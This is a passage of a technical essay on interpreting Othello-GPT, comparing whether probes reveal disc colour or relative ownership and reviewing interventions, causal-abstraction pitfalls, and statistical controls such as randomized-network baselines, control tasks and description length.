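The scoring doesn't distinguish between the two accounts either. On Black's turn, changing a disc from white to black is the same as changing it from "theirs" to "mine", so both edits should produce the same legal moves. The result favours ownership because Nanda and colleagues used the same directions on both players' turns. If the network used colour, a fixed direction would push a disc towards the same colour on every turn. At best, it would work on one player's turns and do nothing on the other's. With equal numbers of each, the average would be about 1.4 errors, rather than the reported 0.10.

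Other descriptions of the board pass the test at least partly. Nanda and colleagues found a direction for "this disc changed sides on the last move". Subtracting it for a disc that had just flipped cut the average number of errors from 1.69 to 0.49. Lee and colleagues repeated the board edits on 1,000 new cases with two methods. One used separate directions for each square, and the other used tensor product probes, which build every direction from one vector for the square and one for its state. Both methods left almost no errors, even with several edits at once, though the team tried a range of strengths for each case.

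An intervention can work even if its direction is inexact. Chawla and colleagues trained one network on both ordinary Othello and a variant that removes enclosed discs. The probe directions for the two games had an average cosine similarity of about 0.67, where 1 means identical, yet each game's directions worked almost as well for editing the other game's boards as for editing its own. A larger multiplier can make up for a direction that is only partly aligned with the right one.

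Even when an edit succeeds, the network may have another route to its answer. Late in the game, Othello-GPT often gets the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the full board, which suggests a shortcut. Edits to the board representation still work in this phase, cutting the average number of errors from 1.99 to 0.11.

### Removing the ownership directions

A network could hold spare copies of the board, and editing one would not reveal the others. Nanda points out that Othello-GPT was trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network and so encourages redundancy.

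Singh and colleagues looked for other copies of each square's encoding by deleting the one they had found. They trained a linear probe for each square on layer 5 activations from 50,000 games, and the probes were 99.4% accurate on 10,000 other games. A three-class probe's answer depends only on the differences between its class scores, so it uses two directions. The team set the activations' components along both directions to zero, and new linear probes trained on what was left were 33% accurate.

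Singh and colleagues conclude that the representation is unique. Taken at face value, the result rules out a second linear copy of ownership at that layer, but not a nonlinear one, because they did not retrain a nonlinear probe. The test would also miss a linear copy of colour, since a linear probe can't multiply colour by turn to recover ownership. The evidence against a linear copy of colour is that linear colour probes score poorly.

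The 33% is also oddly low. Nanda and colleagues got 61.8% of squares right without using any activations, by always choosing each square's most common state at that point in the game. A probe should still be able to estimate the move number from the activations, because the directions for the other 63 squares encode how many are empty. If the team averaged accuracy equally over the three classes, guessing would score 33%, but knowing the rough move number should raise that score too. The second probe may therefore have trained badly, which would weaken even the narrower conclusion.

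### Flexible maps fit any algorithm

In the Othello work, researchers trained a probe to predict the board state, then used it to edit the network's activations. Methods based on causal abstraction instead fit the edit itself. A researcher first proposes an algorithm that the network might implement, with an intermediate variable such as the colour of D5. An alignment map, an invertible function φ, then converts the activations into new coordinates, and the researcher reserves some of these for the variable.

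The test runs the network on two inputs and copies the reserved coordinates from one run into the other. It then uses the inverse of φ to convert the result back into activations, and the run continues. The output should match the algorithm's output after the same swap. The share of swaps for which the outputs match is the interchange intervention accuracy, and gradient descent adjusts φ to raise it.

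Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if φ can be any invertible function, a perfect map exists between any algorithm and any network under five assumptions:

- One could list all the possible inputs, as with finite strings of text.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
- At every layer, some activations lead to each possible output.
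- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to match the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

Since the activations identify the input exactly, φ can act as a lookup table that maps each swapped combination to activations that produce the required output. An Othello algorithm based on colour and turn would therefore pass in the same network as one based on ownership.

The experiments went beyond the theorem by finding maps that fitted networks that could not do the task. In one task, a small network receives four vectors and must say whether the first pair matches if and only if the second pair does. When the network's weights were random, the most flexible maps still reached over 80% accuracy. In another task, language models read a sentence about two people and predict which of them receives something. Flexible maps were almost perfectly accurate for Pythia models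 with random weights. Linear maps approached that accuracy only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy rose roughly as the model's own accuracy did.

The theorem proves only that a map exists, not that a researcher could learn one that works on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues found low accuracy when they tested the language-model maps on names absent from the maps' training data, so testing on new kinds of input is a useful check.

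Linear maps may miss a nonlinear code, while unrestricted maps can find any code. Starting with linear maps has some practical support. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model using a nonlinearly encoded causal variable, although small recurrent networks contain nonlinear codes.

The Othello edits are less exposed to this problem than a fitted alignment map. Researchers trained the probes to predict the board, not to produce the right moves, so the change in moves was an independent test. The nonlinear probe also did poorly on a network with random weights. Choosing the edit strength and layers by their effect on the moves leaves some room for overfitting, but far less than fitting a whole map.

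### Linear maps can mislead too

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that restricting maps to linear functions doesn't remove the problem. Suppose one direction separates the inputs by some property, and an unrelated direction steers the output. A linear map can combine the two directions so that swapping the property appears to change the output, even though the network never connects them.

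One demonstration used a deliberately absurd rule, that a feminine subject takes a plural verb. A nearly linear search for this rule should fail in a competent language model, but linear maps made the rule appear to hold in Pythia-1b.

A more plausible case was carrying the one in two-digit addition. In Llama 3.1 8B, two dimensions found with linear maps seemed to hold the carry, and editing them changed the tens digit as predicted. But deleting both lowered accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. This is strong evidence that the model hardly needed those dimensions to add, but not proof, because models can sometimes compensate for a deletion.

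For the carry and the absurd rule, the direction that separated the inputs was perpendicular to the one that steered the output, which is another reason for caution. When the feature was genuine (whether the subject is singular or plural), the two directions could line up. In Othello, Nanda and colleagues used the same directions to read ownership and to change the moves, which makes an accidental link less likely.

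### An edit on which colour and ownership disagree

To separate two targets, a researcher needs an edit for which the targets predict different moves, and should not fit that edit to the moves. In Othello, a change of turn makes this possible.

We can train a linear probe only on White's turns, where "white" and "mine" are the same label. For each square, we then take the probe's direction from "black" to "white" and add it to the network's activations on one of Black's turns. This edit makes the disc white if the network uses colour, but black if it uses ownership, because "mine" means black on Black's turns.

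After Black plays C5 and White replies at E6, Black has discs on C5, D4 and D5, White has discs on E4, E5 and E6, and Black is to move. The researcher edits D5 and E5 together. Under the ownership account, both should become black, so only E5 changes. Under the colour account, both should become white, so only D5 changes. Since a change is expected under both accounts, a failed edit supports neither.

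Another option is to change the turn variable from Black to White and leave the discs alone. A network that combines colour with turn should then predict White's legal moves, while one that relies on ownership should keep predicting Black's.

| Edit | Legal moves if the network uses ownership | Legal moves if it uses colour and turn |
|---|---|---|
| None | F3, F4, F5, F6, F7 | F3, F4, F5, F6, F7 |
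| Add the White-turn directions at D5 and E5 | E3, E7, F3, F4, F7 | D6, F4, F5, F6 |
| Reverse the turn variable | F3, F4, F5, F6, F7 | B5, C3, C4, C6 |

In the turn test, an edit that was too weak would also leave the moves unchanged, so the researcher should use a probe at later layers to check that the reversal has lasted.

A full experiment would need many positions, preferably from the middle of the game, because Nanda found that the activations are unusual near the start and end. Nanda's probes for the two players' turns were nearly negatives of each other, which suggests that the disc edit would produce the moves in the ownership column. If the network uses both variables, changing only one would make them conflict, and the network's predicted moves might match neither column.

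## Ways of finding a better target variable

Researchers have to think of ownership as a possible target variable before they can test it against colour. Nanda thought of it after studying a single neuron, but a researcher could also have found it by splitting the data by player or by working from the rules of the game. Some methods automate the search for new labels, but to find ownership in Othello they would require data on whose turn it is as well as the colour of each disc.

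### Looking at single neurons

Nanda wanted to know how Othello-GPT computes which moves are legal. He took the first 30 moves of a game and made a second version with a different last move, which made playing at C0 illegal. (Nanda numbers rows, columns and layers from 0.) He ran the network on the second version while copying in the activity of one neuron at a time from its run on the first, a technique called activation patching. Copying neuron 1393 in layer 5 reversed about 75% of the drop in the network's score for C0.

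To find out what activates this neuron, Nanda collected the 30 positions with its highest activity, out of about 3,000 from 50 games, and averaged the boards. Some of these positions had a white disc on D1 and a black one on E2, and others had the reverse, so the colours partly cancelled out. The first pattern occurred on odd moves, when Black plays, and the second on even moves. Nanda then multiplied the boards by +1 and −1 on alternate moves and averaged them again. The new average clearly showed that D1 belonged to the opponent and E2 to the player about to move.

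The neuron matters for C0 because C0, D1 and E2 lie on one diagonal. If C0 is empty, a player who owns E2 can legally play at C0 and enclose the opponent's disc on D1. A few other neurons were also easier to interpret using the alternating board. Nanda had already seen attention heads that attended only to every other move, but had not realized what they meant.

The same approach works for other networks. A researcher collects the inputs that activate a neuron most, describes them with several sets of labels, and looks for a set in which one description fits every input. Looking only at the strongest examples can hide part of the neuron's behavior, though. For one neuron that seemed to detect a diagonal pattern, Nanda plotted the full range of activations. Nearly all the high values came from positions with the pattern, but so did many negative ones.

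Singh and colleagues automate this kind of description with decision trees. To check the trees' rules, they switched off the neurons that seemed to detect one way of making a move legal, such as a particular diagonal. Across 48 squares outside the centre, the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of positions where that pattern made it legal, compared with 0.76% of positions where a different pattern did. But the trees used relative labels from the start, so they could not have led anyone to discover those labels. One could search for labels by fitting trees with both colour and ownership and counting how many neurons each explains.

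Inspecting neurons also assumes that single neurons respond to simple combinations of facts. If the network spreads a feature over many neurons, a sparse autoencoder may work better. As *From States to Dynamics* explains, this method learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few of them. It needs no labels, so it could suggest a variable that nobody has considered. But a 2024 report that Singh and colleagues cite found only 9 of 180 board features in Othello-GPT this way.

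### Fitting a separate probe in each context

After finding the alternating pattern, Nanda trained one set of linear probes on odd moves and another on even moves. Both used colour labels. He left out games with passes, as well as the first and last five moves of each game.

To compare the two sets, Nanda subtracted the weights for "white" from the weights for "black", which gave each set one direction per square. The two sets' directions were nearly opposite, so the probes transferred to the other player's turns after a flip. The transfer worked less well in the corners. Corners usually stay empty until late in the game, so the probes may have had too few examples of discs there.

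This suggests a general recipe:

1. Choose a variable that might affect how the network encodes the target, such as the player to move. Each of its values is a context.
2. Train a linear probe within each context, using the same labels throughout.
3. If these probes succeed where a single probe for all contexts fails, compare their directions.
4. Relabel the target to remove the difference, train one probe on all contexts, and test it on new data.

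If the directions in two contexts are opposite, as in Othello, the researcher can reverse the sign of the target in one of them. Perpendicular directions are harder to interpret. Suppose a network steers a robot and stores how far ahead and how far to the right of the robot an object is. A researcher who doesn't know this probes for how far east the object is.

| Robot faces | "East" means | Direction the probe finds |
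|---|---|---|
| North | to the right | right |
| East | ahead | ahead |
| South | to the left | minus right |
| West | behind | minus ahead |

If the four headings are equally common and unrelated to where the object is, the best single set of weights is zero. A researcher who also probes for how far north the object is will find that each quarter turn of the robot rotates both probe directions by 90° within the same plane. Without this second probe, the perpendicular probes for the north and east headings might suggest that the network uses unrelated codes. If the researcher relabels the position as "ahead" and "right", one probe works for every heading.

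Suppose a linear probe recovers the vector of target values y from the activations h, but its weights W_g depend on the context g, so that y = W_g·h. If W_g = A_g·W, where A_g is an invertible matrix and W is the same in every context, then the new target A_g⁻¹·y equals W·h, and a single linear probe can recover it in every context. For Othello, A_g is +1 or −1.

A rotation can also carry the directions out of the original plane, into another part of activation space. Relabelling generally won't help in that case, because the network encodes the same variables in a different part of the space in each context. Chawla and colleagues studied a larger rotation of this general kind by training one network on both ordinary Othello and a version with the same rules but scrambled move tokens. Matching probe directions for the two games had an average cosine similarity of 0.03, no higher than for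 random vectors. The best-fitting rotation raised the similarity to 0.98.

A rotation in 512 dimensions is so flexible that the best one aligned even random sets of directions to 0.68. Chawla and colleagues therefore ran a stricter test. They fitted a single rotation to activations from matching games, then applied it at one layer while the network processed new games of ordinary Othello. The network then predicted the corresponding moves of the scrambled game almost perfectly when they applied the rotation at any layer except the last.

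The method works only if the researcher picks the right context. If Nanda had separated early moves from late ones, each group would have mixed both players' turns, and the colour probes would still have failed.

### Using the symmetry of the rules

The rules of Othello also suggest ownership as a target variable. As before, c is a square's colour, p is the turn variable, and m = p·c is the square's relative label. A move is legal if its square is empty (c = 0) and, in at least one direction, the next squares hold one or more discs of colour −p followed by a disc of colour p.

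We can remove p from this condition by multiplying every colour in it by p, since p² = 1. The move is legal if its square has m = 0 and, in at least one direction, the next one or more squares have m = −1 and the square after them has m = +1. Positions with the same relative board therefore have the same legal moves, whoever is to move.

A program could also follow a whole game using only the relative board, without representing colour. Each move sets m to +1 on the square played and on every enclosed square, and then all the signs reverse because the opponent moves next.

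For another task, a researcher would look for a change to the world state that leaves the correct output the same, and then probe for whatever that change preserves. In Othello, the change is to switch the colour of every disc and whose turn it is. Rotating the board doesn't qualify because the legal moves rotate with it. Nanda later found the same observation about colours in Haoxing Du's analysis of networks that play Go.

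In chess, White's pawns move up the board and Black's move down, so swapping the sides preserves the legal moves only if one also mirrors the board and the moves. This symmetry suggests labels such as "my pawn on my second rank", whereas the relative labels that Karvonen used keep each square fixed. To test whether a model uses the mirrored labels, one could compare the probe for e2 on White's turns with the probe for e7 on Black's.

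The symmetry proves that ownership is sufficient for finding legal moves, but not that a network uses it, because colour and turn together are also sufficient. Nanda and colleagues note that relative labels seem sensible for Othello "in hindsight", but it took probes and interventions to show that the network used them.

The proof still holds when a player has to pass, because p refers to whoever moves next. But if the game record lists only the squares played, labels based on the move count can be wrong after a pass. Chawla and colleagues include a token for a skipped turn in their vocabulary, so the move count still determines whose turn it is.

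Without such a token, the network has to check the whole board for legal moves by the opponent to determine whose turn is next. After a move that forces a pass, the middle layers might therefore assign every disc to the wrong player, and later layers might correct the error. Nanda's original probes couldn't have detected this because he had excluded games with passes.

### Learning the new labels from data

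Statisticians have long had methods for finding a useful transformation automatically. Breiman and Friedman (1982), in *Estimating Optimal Transformations for Multiple Regression and Correlation*, introduced alternating conditional expectations, or ACE. With one predictor x and one target y, ACE looks for functions θ and φ that minimize

E[(θ(y) − φ(x))²] / Var(θ(y)).

Without the variance in the denominator, ACE could achieve zero error by setting both functions to the same constant. The functions can take almost any shape. If y is a category, θ gives each category a numerical score.

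The original method transforms the predictors as well as the target. To use it with a linear probe, one can restrict φ to a weighted sum of the activations, w·h + b, and let only the target change:

1. Rescale the target to have mean 0 and variance 1.
2. Fit a linear probe to it.
3. For each original value of the target, average the probe's predictions. Rescale these averages and use them as the new target.
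4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the error stops falling.

Suppose a researcher labels examples by distance r, which is equally often 0, 1, 2 or 3, but the network stores r².

| Distance r | Stored value r² | Starting target | First probe's prediction | New target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1.34 | −0.96 | −1.00 |
| 1 | 1 | −0.45 | −0.68 | −0.71 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.45 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 9 | 1.34 | 1.51 | 1.57 |

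The first probe has an R² of 0.92. The new target is exactly (r² − 3.5)/3.5, so the second probe has an R² of 1. The researcher could recognize the r² term because the gaps between successive values of the new target are in the ratio 1:3:5.

In one test, Breiman and Friedman generated 200 points from y = exp(sin x + noise), and ACE recovered curves close to log y and sin x. Across 100 such datasets, the average correlation between the transformed variables was 0.808, compared with 0.814 for the true transformations.

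Canonical correlation analysis solves a similar problem in a single calculation. The researcher supplies several functions of the target, such as r, r² and log r. The method finds the weighted sum of these functions and the weighted sum of activations that correlate most strongly with each other. It then finds further pairs, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones.

Neither method would find ownership from colour labels alone. Black and white squares have nearly the same average activations, so step 3 of the adapted ACE method would give them nearly the same score. These scores would separate empty squares from occupied ones with a correlation close to 1, but would not show who owns the discs.

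The researcher therefore has to include the turn, which gives six categories, such as "black, White to move". Suppose the activations encode only a square's ownership, whether it is occupied, and whose turn it is. Canonical correlation analysis would find three correlations of 1 and two of 0. The perfectly correlated variables would include ownership but not colour.

When several correlations are equal, the method can return any mixture of the variables, such as ownership plus half the turn variable. Buja and Kass, in *Some Observations on ACE Methodology*, warn of a similar problem with ACE and recommend examining several of the best solutions. They also point out that if the data fall into two separate clusters, ACE can reach a correlation of 1 just by telling the clusters apart and miss the pattern within each. The split between empty and occupied squares could hide ownership in a similar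 way.

ACE can handle some products. When Breiman and Friedman generated data from y = x₁·x₂, it found the logarithms of the absolute values, which turn the product into a sum. This doesn't help with colour, because colour, turn and ownership are each 1 or −1 on an occupied square, so all their information is in the sign, which taking the absolute value discards.

### Adding structure to the probe

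A researcher can also change how the probe combines the activations. Lee and Kondor give the example of structural probes for syntax, which need quadratic geometry. These probes apply a linear map to each word's activations, then use the squared distance between the results for two words to predict how many steps apart the words are in the sentence's grammatical tree.

The tensor product probes that Lee and colleagues introduced in May 2026 remain linear in the activations, but build each direction from a vector r_s for the square s and a vector f_c for the state c. They also learn a linear map that turns the activations into a matrix B. The score for state c on square s is

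score(s, c) = r_sᵀ B f_c.

The same vector for D4 therefore appears in the scores for all three of its states, and the same vector for "mine" appears in the scores for all 64 squares.

Lee and colleagues tested whether this structure fits Othello-GPT better than ordinary compression, which keeps only the most important dimensions of the linear probe's weights.

| Probe | Number of weights | Accuracy |
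|---|---|---|
| Separate linear directions | 98,304 | 99% |
| Tensor product, 52 numbers per square and 2 per state | 56,582 | 99% |
| Compressed linear probe, similar size | about 57,000 | 85% |
| Compressed linear probe, larger | about 85,000 | 99% |

The state vectors separate empty squares from occupied ones along one axis, and the current player's discs from the opponent's along another. The square vectors partly reproduce the layout of the board, even though the probe receives no information about which squares are adjacent. For a typical square, about 60% of the most similar vectors belong to its neighbours on the board.

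The number of rows and columns between two squares explains 54% of the variation in how similar their vectors are. To see how much of this comes from the network, the team replaced its activations with sums of random vectors, one for each square and its state. The figure fell to 24%, and it was 3% for a probe trained on boards with randomly chosen states. The positions that occur in Othello therefore account for part of this pattern, but the network's activations add to it.

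Lee and colleagues don't claim that Othello-GPT computes tensor products. Different square vectors can produce identical scores if the linear map changes to compensate, so the probe doesn't identify a unique set of parts. With 64 numbers per square, the probe can reproduce the separate linear directions. Researchers also have to decide in advance which parts to look for, so the method would miss any structure they didn't specify.

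These probes already used relative labels, but a modified probe could look for such labels itself. It would train on colour labels and learn separate state vectors for Black's turns and White's turns, but use the same square vectors and linear map for both. If the network stores ownership, "black" on Black's turns should get nearly the same vector as "white" on White's turns, apart from a possible shift common to all three states.

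## How a search over targets can mislead, and how to check it

A linear probe can always read some target variable, whatever the network has learned, so a researcher who keeps trying new targets will eventually find one that works. Finding one is evidence about the network only if the search could have failed.

### Every network is linear under some target

For any network and any fixed vector w, we can define the target for input x as w·h(x), where h(x) is the vector of activations. A linear probe with weights w predicts this target perfectly on every input, even if the network's own weights are random.

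When there are few states, sensible-looking targets have the same problem as that artificial one. Suppose the environment has N states, with activations h₁, …, h_N of d numbers each. Appending a 1 to each vector, to allow for the probe's constant term, gives gᵢ = (hᵢ, 1). The activations are affinely independent if no gᵢ is a weighted sum of the others. Since each gᵢ has d + 1 entries, this is possible only if N ≤ d + 1.

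The gᵢ form the rows of a matrix G. A probe with weights w and constant b produces the N outputs G·(w, b). Because the rows are linearly independent, G has rank N, so for any N outputs, some w and b produce them, and every function of the state is therefore linearly readable.

A linear probe can fit any labels on affinely independent points, but n points can be affinely independent only in n − 1 or more dimensions. A linear probe can therefore fail on XOR in two dimensions, where the four points can't be affinely independent, but not once the network stores the product of the two inputs as a third dimension. Othello-GPT's activations have 512 dimensions, so up to 513 of them can be affinely independent. Othello has only 316 legal sequences of one to four moves, so if their activations were affinely independent, a probe trained and tested on them could match any labels. The 1,396 sequences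 of exactly five moves are too many to be affinely independent in 512 dimensions.

A probe can fit even random embeddings if they have more dimensions than there are tokens. Liu and colleagues mention this danger in a footnote about the planetary network of Vafa and colleagues, which had 7,000 coordinate tokens and only 768 dimensions.

Testing the probe on states left out of training solves the problem of too few states, because the probe then has to generalize. But a linear probe can still read the target w·h(x) on every new input, because that target is a linear function of the activations h(x). "Linear under some parameterization" is therefore informative only if the researcher fixed the class of targets independently of the activations.

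### Lucky targets

One way for a search to mislead is through selection noise. Suppose a researcher tries K worthless binary targets, each with a true accuracy of 50%, on n independent test cases. Each measured accuracy has a standard deviation of 1/(2√n), and the best of them has an expected value of about

1/2 + a_K/(2√n),

where a_K is the expected maximum of K independent draws from a standard normal distribution. For 50 targets a_K is 2.25, so with 1,000 test cases the best target should score about 53.6%. The expected best score rises slowly with the number of targets: about 55.1% for a thousand and 57.7% for a million.

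The test cases in a board game aren't independent, however. A disc that keeps its colour for twenty moves gives twenty cases that a probe may get right or wrong together. If each game contributes k positions, and the correlation between the probe's successes on any two positions from the same game is ρ, the n cases are equivalent to only n/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent ones. The table applies this formula to 50 worthless targets and 1,000 positions, 50 from each of 20 games.

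| Correlation within a game | Equivalent independent cases | Expected best score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 53.6% |
| 0.1 | 169 | 58.6% |
| 0.5 | 39 | 68.0% |
| 1 | 20 | 75.1% |

A test on 20 games could thus give a worthless target a high score. Nanda and colleagues tested on 1,000 held-out games. Even with perfect correlation within each game, the best of 50 worthless targets should reach only about 53.6%, so luck can't explain a rise from 75% to over 99%.

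### Flexible targets

The other danger is that a probe may succeed because of how the researcher chose the labels, rather than how the model encodes the board. Let c = ±1 be a disc's colour, and let the new label be s·c, where the researcher sets the sign s by some rule. If s may depend only on whose turn it is, there are four possible rules. Reversing every sign swaps the names of the two classes, so the four rules give only two distinct targets, colour and ownership.

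Suppose instead that s may depend on the set of legal moves. In the middle of the game, most positions in a sample would each have a unique set, so the researcher could choose nearly every sign separately. For any weights w, even in a random network, some table of signs would make s·c agree with the sign of w·h. The table would fail on new games because they mostly contain sets that aren't in it.

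Testing on new games won't reveal every flexible target. For example, the label could be whether D3 is a legal move. If a network plays legally, a linear probe on its last layer should predict this label well however the network encodes the discs, because the network computes its output scores as weighted sums of nearly the same activations. The labelling program has already applied the rules of Othello, so the probe's success is mostly evidence about the output. By contrast, changing the labels from colour to ownership doesn't make it easier to work out which discs have flipped, since both labels depend on that equally.

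A target can also contain too little information. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) gives an example from physics, where researchers look for a few variables that predict their own future without the rest of the system. A description that sets every state to zero does this perfectly. It passed the standard test on 124 of 129 chaotic systems, but it failed every time on a second test that required the description to preserve chosen measurements. A linear probe would likewise predict a constant target perfectly.

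A sensible requirement is that one can recover the original labels from the new ones plus a few named variables. Ownership meets this requirement because colour is ownership times turn, but the list of legal moves doesn't, because different boards can allow the same moves.

A new target can mislead even when the original variables can be recovered from it. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, applied an invertible nonlinear function to the state of a simulated cart and pole. Linear decoding of the original variables became poor, while nonlinear decoding stayed perfect. A researcher who applied the same function to the labels would have found a perfectly linear encoding. The conversion between labels therefore has to be simple, and the researcher has to choose it without fitting it to the activations.

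### Declaring candidates and splitting the data

Writing down the candidate targets before looking at any scores limits both errors. It fixes K for the noise calculation, and it stops the researcher from adding exceptions to a target until the probe succeeds. *How High Is 0.6?* has a similar rule for input floors, under which researchers use the scientific question, not the probe's scores, to choose which simple inputs to compare with.

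Nanda found ownership by exploring, and a list of targets written in advance would have included it only if someone had already thought of it. Exploration is harmless if the confirmation uses different data. The researcher can try any target on the search set, then choose one and test it once on the confirmation set. Each game should go entirely into one set, since neighbouring positions share most of their discs.

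Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider recorded 1,000 episodes of 100 steps for each environment and assigned complete episodes to training or testing. They also trained four copies of each model from different random seeds, and compared each probe's error with that of a control with shuffled targets. For positions and angles, the error was mostly 0% to 7% of the control's. For velocities, it was 3% to 22%.

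Testing a target on networks trained from different seeds matters because the target can fit quirks of a single trained network. To confirm a result on a new network, the researcher keeps the target's definition but trains a new probe, since the new network will use different directions. Hazineh and colleagues provided this kind of check for ownership by replicating the result on their own Othello network.

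### Running the search where there is nothing to find

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis found parts of the brain that appeared to respond. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has the same weakness, and cites reports that probes, sparse autoencoders and causal methods have produced plausible explanations of random networks.

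The proposed remedy is to run the whole analysis on B randomized networks as well. If T is the score on the trained network, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of randomized networks scoring at least T) / (B + 1).

The smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, with 20 randomized networks and 1/101, or 0.0099, with 100. For a search over targets, T must be the best score from the whole search, and each randomized network must go through the same search, with every target, layer and probe setting. Testing only the winning target on the randomized networks would compare the best of many scores from the trained network with a single score from each randomized network.

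The comparison can change a conclusion considerably. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reran three kinds of probe, each against 100 randomized models.

| Target | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | BERT | Every layer beat guessing, but none differed significantly from random networks |
| Parts of speech | BERT | Only the middle layers beat random networks |
| Latitude and longitude of places | Pythia-160m | R² was already about 0.45 in the embeddings; random later layers lowered it to about 0.38, while trained ones raised it slightly |

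For the map coordinates, the randomized models kept their trained embeddings, so the comparison isolated what the later layers add. Randomizing the embeddings too would have tested the model as a whole. Which control to use depends on the claim. Random rotations of the activations, which the same paper lists as a possible control, are useless for a linear probe because rotating the probe's weights in the same way restores every score.

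Shuffled labels are another control, but a careless shuffle makes the control too easy to beat. If we shuffle labels among individual positions in Othello, a full board may get the labels of an empty one, and any probe that detects how far the game has gone will beat the control. We should instead swap labels between games at the same move number. Giving each game the complete label history of another also preserves the long runs in which a disc doesn't change.

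*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a similar design for probes that predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's reasoning will recover the answer. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. One control gives all the states at a position the same random label. A second shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the second control, by an average AUROC margin of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other.

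When a search reports every target that passes a test, instead of only the best one, the researcher needs to know what share of them are false positives. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) estimates this with knockoffs, artificial copies of the features that keep their correlations with one another but carry no extra information about the labels. A feature counts as a discovery only if it predicts the labels clearly better than its copy. The method selected 129 features while keeping the expected share of false discoveries at or below 10%.

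### What control tasks measure

The control task in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) gives every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which the word keeps wherever it occurs. "Dog" might always be labeled a verb. Since no rule connects words to their labels, a probe has to identify each word and memorize its label.

They tested probes on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018.

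| Probe | Real parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Two-layer, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Two-layer, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large two-layer probe gains 0.1 points on the real task and more than 20 on the control, so its extra capacity mostly helps it memorize.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on random labels must come from the probe alone. Each random label depends on which word is present, and a model's activations usually contain that information. The paper's own method scored 74.48% on a random-label task, which would have made it the least selective method in the comparison, although another test had suggested otherwise.

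Control tasks also can't be used to choose between targets. The random labels would be the same whether the real ones were colour or ownership, so the two targets would differ in selectivity by the same amount as in accuracy. A control task limits the flexibility of the probe, but a search over targets also requires limiting the flexibility of the labels.

### Charging for the target in bits

Description length can measure both kinds of flexibility on one scale. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, imagine that Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels. The score is the number of bits she needs to send him the labels.

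In the online version, Alice sends a first block of t₁ labels without compression, which takes t₁·log₂C bits for C classes. She and the receiver then train the same probe on those labels. Alice uses the probe's predictions to compress the next block, using −log₂ p(y) bits for each label y, where p(y) is the probability the probe gives that label. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat. A probe that needs many examples predicts the early blocks badly, so Alice has to send more bits. Another version directly counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights.

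Description length can reverse a ranking based on accuracy. On ELMo's embeddings, a probe was more accurate on random labels (96.3%) than on real parts of speech (93.7%), but the random labels took 267,000 bits to encode and the real ones only 163,000. Accuracy gave the wrong ranking in 8 of the 10 probe settings that Voita and Titov tried on this layer, while description length gave the right one in all 10.

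Voita and Titov charge for the probe and the labels, but not for the choice of target. A search needs a third term:

total = bits for the target's definition + bits for the probe + bits for the labels.

The receiver must also be able to reconstruct the original labels. Otherwise, a constant target would win, because it costs nothing to send.

A rough example is the colour of the discs on one square in 1,000 Othello positions. The square is occupied in about 530 of them. Suppose Bob knows which ones, and whose turn it is in each. The table doesn't count the probe itself, and it uses the error rates estimated earlier for linear probes on occupied squares.

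| Method | Bits for the target | Bits for the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Predict colour, wrong for 47% of discs | 0 | about 529 |
| Predict ownership, wrong for 0.75%, then multiply by turn | 1 | about 34 |
| Choose a separate sign for every disc | 530 | 0 |

Choosing a target from a list of K takes log₂K bits, or 5.6 for a list of 50. Choosing ownership from a list of two takes one bit and saves about 495. The table of signs makes the probe perfect but takes as many bits as sending the colours directly. The number of bits depends on the list and on the language for writing definitions, so the researcher should fix both in advance.

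### Looking at the same test set many times

Researchers often check a test score, change the target and check again. The test set then influences later choices, and the simple noise calculation no longer applies. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) show in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* that if k bits are enough to describe all the earlier results that influenced a choice, the probability of a misleading outcome grows by a factor of at most 2ᵏ, so researchers can limit the risk by using less information from the test set.

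If a probe's true accuracy on a binary target is 50%, its chance of scoring 75% or more on 1,000 independent test cases is below e⁻¹²⁵, or about 2⁻¹⁸⁰, by a standard inequality. Even if the researcher's choices had used 100 bits of information from the test set, the chance would be below about 2⁻⁸⁰. Reusing the test set is therefore a serious concern for gains of a few points, but not for a gain as large as the one in Othello.

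Dwork and colleagues also provide a procedure called Thresholdout, which stands between the researcher and the holdout set:

1. The researcher submits a quantity to check, such as the accuracy of a probe for a new target.
2. The procedure computes its average on the training set and on the holdout set.
3. If the two differ by less than a threshold, such as 0.01 plus some random noise, it returns the training average. The researcher learns only that the two roughly agree.
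4. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout average with noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget.
5. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

With Thresholdout, the number of checks can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout set, as long as few of them reveal overfitting. The guarantee assumes independent samples, so in Othello each sample should be a whole game. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) recommends using such methods while exploring and keeping a separate set to confirm results before publication. If the games are synthetic, generating new ones is simpler than either approach. Thresholdout is more useful when data are scarce, as with recordings of human play.

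None of this protects against flexible labels. The target w·h(x) would always pass Thresholdout, because a probe predicts it equally accurately on the training and holdout sets.

### Confirming the target with an intervention

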